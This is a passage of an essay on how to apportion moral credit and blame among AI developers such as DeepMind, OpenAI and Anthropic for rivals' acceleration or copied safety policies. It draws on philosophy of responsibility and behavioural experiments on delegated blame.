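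Fault sets a firmer limit on responsibility, because a founder is to blame for a later event only if founding the company was wrong or careless and the event is the kind of danger that made it so. It is hard to find any fault in starting DeepMind in 2010, or in selling it later, since owners are entitled to sell a company. OpenAI's founders were careless in one respect, because they seem not to have asked how Google might react to a competitor. Google's haste after ChatGPT is an example of the danger they overlooked, unlike the quarrel that produced Anthropic. Any blame they deserve therefore extends more easily to Google's haste than to Anthropic's founding, even though Anthropic depended on OpenAI far more than Google did.

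Blame needs a stopping point, even if causation may not have one. If DeepMind helped to cause OpenAI and OpenAI helped to cause Anthropic, DeepMind was probably among Anthropic's causes. But if blame carried over in the same way, almost everybody would be guilty of almost everything, and we could no longer use blame to pick out the people who should have acted differently.

Sartorio faced another regress, about a single person's responsibility. If people could be responsible for something only by causing it, and also had to be responsible for the cause, they would have to be responsible for an endless series of earlier things. Sartorio avoids this by applying the requirement only to outcomes in the outside world, not to a person's own acts. Google's responsibility can likewise begin with its own decision to hurry, and Anthropic's with its founders' decision to start a company. We can hold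 either company responsible without tracing the causes back to DeepMind, and neither can shift its own responsibility onto those who acted earlier.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

The Shapley value assumes that there is a total to divide among the parties. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses it to divide a group's blame, makes this assumption explicit by requiring that all of the blame go to the group's members. Fischer and Ravizza doubt that responsibility is limited to a fixed total. They think Charlie and Betty may each be fully responsible for the president's death, though neither is solely responsible.

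Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* compares two pairs of assassins. In the first case either bullet alone would kill the victim, while in the second the victim is so hardy that it takes both, though neither assassin knows this. If causing a death means producing it, each assassin in the first case fully causes the death and each in the second only partly causes it. If it means that the death depends on what you do, each assassin in the second case causes more of it, because only there could either have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein does not choose between these ideas. Chockler and Halpern's measure and the Shapley value are both based on dependence, so they give triggers higher scores when Birch needs two launches than when either would be enough.

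But it is hard to see why the victim's constitution should change how much blame the assassins deserve, since they knew nothing about it. Likewise, a developer usually can't tell whether its rival will panic at one launch or only at two, and its decision is equally careless either way.

Bernstein notes that many people feel each contributor is less responsible when there are many of them, as when a hundred assassins each press a button and any one press would fire the fatal missile. If blame did shrink in this way, a laboratory planning a reckless launch could reduce its guilt by persuading four competitors to launch on the same day.

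Dividing a total also leads to bad decisions. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, credits Parfit with settling this in 1984. To adapt his argument to laboratories, suppose three are about to begin a joint delay that will lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, whether or not a fourth joins. The fourth could instead do its own safety work, which would lower the risk by 0.4 points. If credit for the delay is divided equally, the fourth gets 0.5 points for joining, so joining looks better. But joining would not lower the risk any further, and its own safety work would lower it by another 0.4 points.

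Compensation is different, because the victims' loss is a definite sum and they shouldn't receive it three times. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, show that damages can be divided according to causation or misconduct. If Birch's untested system does $90 million of damage after the two launches, Birch would pay $60 million under the Shapley value, and Alder and Cedar would pay $15 million each. If Alder had faked its demonstration and Cedar had done nothing wrong, Alder would pay more and Cedar nothing under a division by misconduct.

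Even then, a company should sometimes pay more than its share. If Birch goes bankrupt, the victims are $60 million short. Courts in many countries would let them recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who could then try to collect from the rest. The same rule makes sense for the cost of preventing a catastrophe. If a developer wrongly helped to start a rush, and its rivals refuse to pay for the safety work that the rush has made urgent, the developer may have to pay for more than its share of that work.

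## Credit and blame for how rivals respond to a safety-focused developer

A developer can influence its rivals for better or worse. If one company publishes a good safety test and its competitors adopt it, they do so freely, just as they do when they speed up development. Blomberg's argument about responsibility for other people's free acts covers wrongdoing but not praise. A company that enters the field for the sake of safety needs an account of both, because it may want credit when rivals copy its safeguards and no blame when they speed up. Both effects depend on rivals' choices, so the company needs a reason to count one and not the other.

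### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has made rivals' responses part of its strategy. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly. In a later version, Anthropic wrote that it hoped the policy would be "a prototype for other companies".

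Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how it works through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei believed that a company run this way could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Much of that reduction would have to come through other companies' choices, since Anthropic doesn't make anyone else's models safer by being careful with its own.

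There is some evidence that rivals did follow. Anthropic (2026), reviewing the policy after two and a half years, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and counts 11 others that have done so since. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* finds that the three leading companies' frameworks share a basic structure, in which each company looks for set levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biological and chemical weapons.

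The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the other companies to act, just as it doesn't prove that AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie caused China's AI plan. Governments were also pressing for safety frameworks. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and Google DeepMind had published its own a few days earlier. Anthropic probably led other companies to publish sooner and influenced the form of their frameworks, but governments would probably have obtained something similar before long.

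A framework lowers risk only if it changes what a company does. Anthropic also claims that some companies have added filters like its own against bioweapons requests. This is better evidence of such a change, because a filter changes the product itself and anyone can test whether it works.

### The charge that Anthropic sped up its rivals

Zarkesh, the former employee who accuses Anthropic of accelerating the race, says the company put competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He therefore acknowledges a downside as well as claiming credit. He argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy as a whole, so the main issue is how large the two effects are.

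Critics can point to how hard Anthropic competes. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine complaints about the company, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

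Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. One of them, reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, was to delay the wider release of its powerful Mythos models. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay lowered the direct risk from Anthropic's own systems. It may also have reduced the pressure on rivals somewhat, though less if they knew what the models could do.

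According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation in September 2026. He said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His remark does not show which company made the other hurry. No evidence about Anthropic's effect on rivals is as strong as the evidence that Google planned to take more risk after ChatGPT. Anthropic's leaders accept that it has accelerated the field, but nobody knows by how much.

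### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its AI safety policy. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic removed the commitment to halt development if its models got ahead of its safety measures. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to set public, non-binding safety goals.

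Anthropic explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that no company could yet secure its models against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take government help. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

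Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This assumes that rivals would not slow down much if Anthropic did. Rivals might well copy its safety framework but ignore its pause, because adopting a framework is less of a burden than a long delay. They might also speed up in response to competition from Anthropic without slowing down if it paused.

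But by the same reasoning, the race to the top has limits. If rivals copy only the safeguards that are easy to adopt, they will copy less as safeguards become more demanding, and Anthropic expects the most powerful models to need the most demanding ones. The credit Anthropic can claim for early frameworks is therefore weak evidence that rivals will follow its example when the danger is greatest.

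Rivals can also copy a developer that weakens its safety commitments. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) appeared less than five months after Anthropic's change, but those companies had their own commercial reasons to retreat. If rivals did loosen their policies because Anthropic had loosened its own, Anthropic would be partly responsible, on the same grounds that it claims credit for those policies.

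Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change, replies that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it does not address the worry about rivals, who may follow Anthropic's example whether or not its policy allowed the change.

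On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center objected specifically to the loss of Anthropic's commitments to pause. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

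One signatory, Christopher Kutz, holds that complicity requires an intention to take part in a joint act. The signatories did not need his theory or any other account of complicity, because every charge in the statement concerns Anthropic's own conduct. They describe Anthropic and its rivals as racing, but do not say that Anthropic made its rivals go faster. The statement is therefore evidence of how many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but not of how much risk Anthropic has added through its rivals' choices.

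### A ledger of added risk

Some invented figures show why the treatment of rivals' responses matters so much. Suppose that a safety-focused entrant adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe through its own systems. It also provokes rivals into an acceleration that adds three points, and rivals copy its safeguards, which takes away one. The entrant's total depends on which responses it counts:

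| Which responses count | Own systems | Provoked acceleration | Copied safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (complete screening) | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Both, in full | +1 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Both, at half weight | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Only the copied safeguards | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The entrant looks harmless only if it counts its rivals' safeguards and ignores their acceleration. If it gives both the same weight, *w*, its total is 1 + 2*w*, which is at least one point.

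Suppose rivals copy much more, so that the copied safeguards remove five points of risk instead of one. Counting both responses in full then gives −1, so the entrant has made the world safer. At half weight the total is 0, and under complete screening it is still +1. A company that raised standards would therefore lose the main argument for its existence under complete screening. Amodei can't rely on complete screening, because his case for founding Anthropic depends on what other companies freely choose to do.

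On the original figures, the entrant makes a catastrophe three percentage points more likely, whichever of these weights is used, so someone deciding whether to found such a company should count both responses in full. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* asks whether a company's scaling is responsible if it induces someone else's irresponsible scaling, and dismisses the matter of fault: "I care about whether we all die." A discount makes more sense afterwards, when people decide how much to praise or blame the founders.

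The amount of credit or blame may also depend on when the acceleration happened. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. If he is right, the acceleration Anthropic provoked in its early years did less harm than critics suppose, but any it provokes today does more. In Gan's model, by contrast, every month of safety research lowers later danger, so early acceleration also matters.

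Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it would not do so alone. It also described self-improving AI as central to its business and said the business would lose to rivals without it. A competitor that reads this learns where Anthropic is heading and that it does not intend to slow down first, so Anthropic could hardly be surprised if the competitor sped up.

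### Reasons to treat credit and blame differently

An entrant could defend counting only the copied safeguards by saying that it intended them but merely foresaw the acceleration. Many moral philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which gives this difference some weight. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, even if it could shorten the patient's life, because the doctor does not intend the death as an end or as a means. Anthropic could make a similar argument. It uses its position at the frontier to influence rivals, but it does not use their haste, and it would be pleased if they copied its safeguards without hurrying.

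But the doctrine also requires the good effect to be large enough to justify the harm. The entrant can't show this without counting the acceleration, and on the original figures the harm is three points and the benefit only one. The lack of a bad intention makes the entrant less blameworthy than a company that set out to panic its rivals, but the three points of harm still count.

Susan Wolf's *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) gives a different argument for treating credit and blame unequally. Wolf holds that people can deserve praise for a good act even if they could not have acted otherwise, but deserve blame for a bad act only if they could have. When we say that someone couldn't tell a lie, for example, we mean it as praise for her honesty. Wolf argues that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has that ability, while someone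 who does wrong has it only if they could have done so instead.

Wolf's view would allow people to praise Anthropic for publishing its safeguards without blaming it for moving fast if its values left it no choice about the safeguards and competition left it no choice about the speed. But Anthropic did have a choice about speed, as it showed by holding back its Mythos models for four months. And because Wolf's asymmetry concerns the agent's own freedom to do otherwise, it gives no reason to think that a rival's freedom removes Anthropic's responsibility for the bad effects of what it does but not for the good ones.

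Someone may also need a good motive to deserve praise, though carelessness is enough to deserve blame. Immanuel Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. He does nothing wrong, but his honesty earns him no moral credit. This makes it harder for an entrant to claim credit, since a reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers. Amodei's nine costly decisions are useful evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about profit would have had less reason to make them. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them.

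A bad motive would not make a safeguard less effective. If a rival copies a filter that Anthropic built to impress investors, the filter still blocks the same requests, so any assessment of Anthropic's influence should count the full benefit. The motive affects only how much people should admire Anthropic for building the filter.

Most people also think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. A driver who has paid for an ambulance is still not allowed to run over a pedestrian, even if the ambulance has saved several lives. If each point of added risk counts double and each point of reduced risk counts once, the entrant's total on the original figures rises from three points to seven. This argument, like the requirement of a good motive, makes the entrant's position worse.

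Counting harm double may be too severe when the same people bear the risk and receive the protection. If an entrant adds four points of risk and the copied safeguards remove five, everyone is safer by one point overall, yet counting harm double would give the entrant a total of +3. Doctors recommend vaccines that injure a few people because each patient is safer with the vaccine than without it. The comparison is imperfect, since patients can refuse a vaccine but the public can't refuse a new AI company. Still, an entrant that lowered everyone's overall risk would have a good answer to people who complained only that it had also added some.

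An entrant can reasonably give different weights to rivals speeding up and rivals copying its safety practices if the evidence for its influence differs. For example, its rivals might have hurried anyway because of Google, but never have published a safety framework without the entrant's example. The entrant would then deserve a little blame for the acceleration and more credit for the copying. But it must apply the same test to both. If other competitors' launches reduce its share of the blame, the governments that were asking for safety frameworks also reduce its share of the credit.

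### How people assign credit and blame

Several experiments have measured how people judge someone who acts through another person. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes one in which a player could share $10 with a poorer player or keep some or all of it. He could also take money through an intermediary, who then had to keep at least that amount and could share only what was left. A fourth player watched and could punish the first. The fourth player punished the first less for taking the whole $10 through the intermediary than for keeping it directly, although the poorer player received nothing either way and the intermediary could not prevent it. In a separate study of mosquito-net donors, the reward for giving fell when Coffman made the charity's role as intermediary more noticeable.

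In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one player hand a decision to another, who was free to choose. Groups of four divided 20 points either equally, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for two players and one each for the other two. One of the two players favoured by the unfair split, the dictator, could choose the split or leave the choice to the other favoured player. One of the disadvantaged players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. In the main version, with 144 participants, people who saw the second player choose unfairly mostly punished that player and punished the dictator very little. Dictators handed over the decision three times as often when they could be punished as when they could not.

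In another version, dictators could hand the decision to a die that had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair division. This spared them some punishment, but less than handing it to a person did. People therefore seem to excuse a dictator more when the outcome depends on someone's free choice than when it depends on chance, even though the discount for uncertainty is the same for both. This helps explain why screening seems natural. The pattern also lasted when 96 people played the game ten times. They did not learn to punish dictators more for handing over the decision, and dictators handed it over increasingly often.

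In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) tested whether the same is true of credit. They ran a similar game online with about 200 people in each version and let the disadvantaged players give out up to seven extra points as a reward. Dictators who made the fair choice themselves got larger rewards than those who left the choice to someone else who then chose fairly. People also gave some points to players who had chosen unfairly, but once this was taken into account, rewards followed much the same pattern as punishments. These results do not support an entrant that claims full credit for its rivals' good choices but accepts no blame for their bad ones.

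Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility that predicted punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or people's intentions. It compares how much each person's act raised the probability of the result. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance of adopting a safety framework, Anthropic's example raised this to 50 per cent, and the rival then adopted one, the two acts together raised the probability by 80 percentage points. Anthropic contributed 30 of those points and the rival 50, so Anthropic would get 37.5 per cent of the credit. Anthropic would get the same share of the blame if its launch raised the chance of a rush from 20 to 50 per cent and the rival then rushed.

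People judge good and bad side effects differently. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment and saying that he doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that he had done so intentionally, but when it helped, 77 per cent said that he had not helped intentionally. Across this experiment and a similar one about an army lieutenant, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful.

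Knobe's results suggest that the public would not readily excuse a developer for an acceleration it foresaw just because it had other aims. But Knobe's chairman doesn't care about the environment, whereas Anthropic says it worries about acceleration and wants rivals to copy its safeguards. People might therefore blame Anthropic less than they blamed the chairman, and praise it more. The chairman's effect on the environment also doesn't depend on a rival's choice.

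Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments on how people judge someone manipulated into causing harm. Participants held the manipulated person less responsible, most of all when the manipulator bypassed that person's own mental states. A product launch doesn't bypass a rival's mental states, so people would probably still blame the rival for harm it causes in response.

These experiments show how people judge, which they sometimes do badly. In Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), dictators could hand the decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who did so still avoided some punishment, and the powerless person was punished more than when the dictator chose directly. The experiments also used small sums, and the dictators gained from the unfair choices they left to others, whereas a developer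 usually loses when a rival speeds up.

Competition can hide who made a decision. *Delegating Responsibility to the Market* describes an experiment in which people reacted less angrily to bad terms when their trading partner had set them through a competitive auction than when the partner had dictated them. They shifted some of the blame to the competitors. A laboratory that says the market sets its pace may likewise be blamed less for it, even if its directors could have chosen a slower one.
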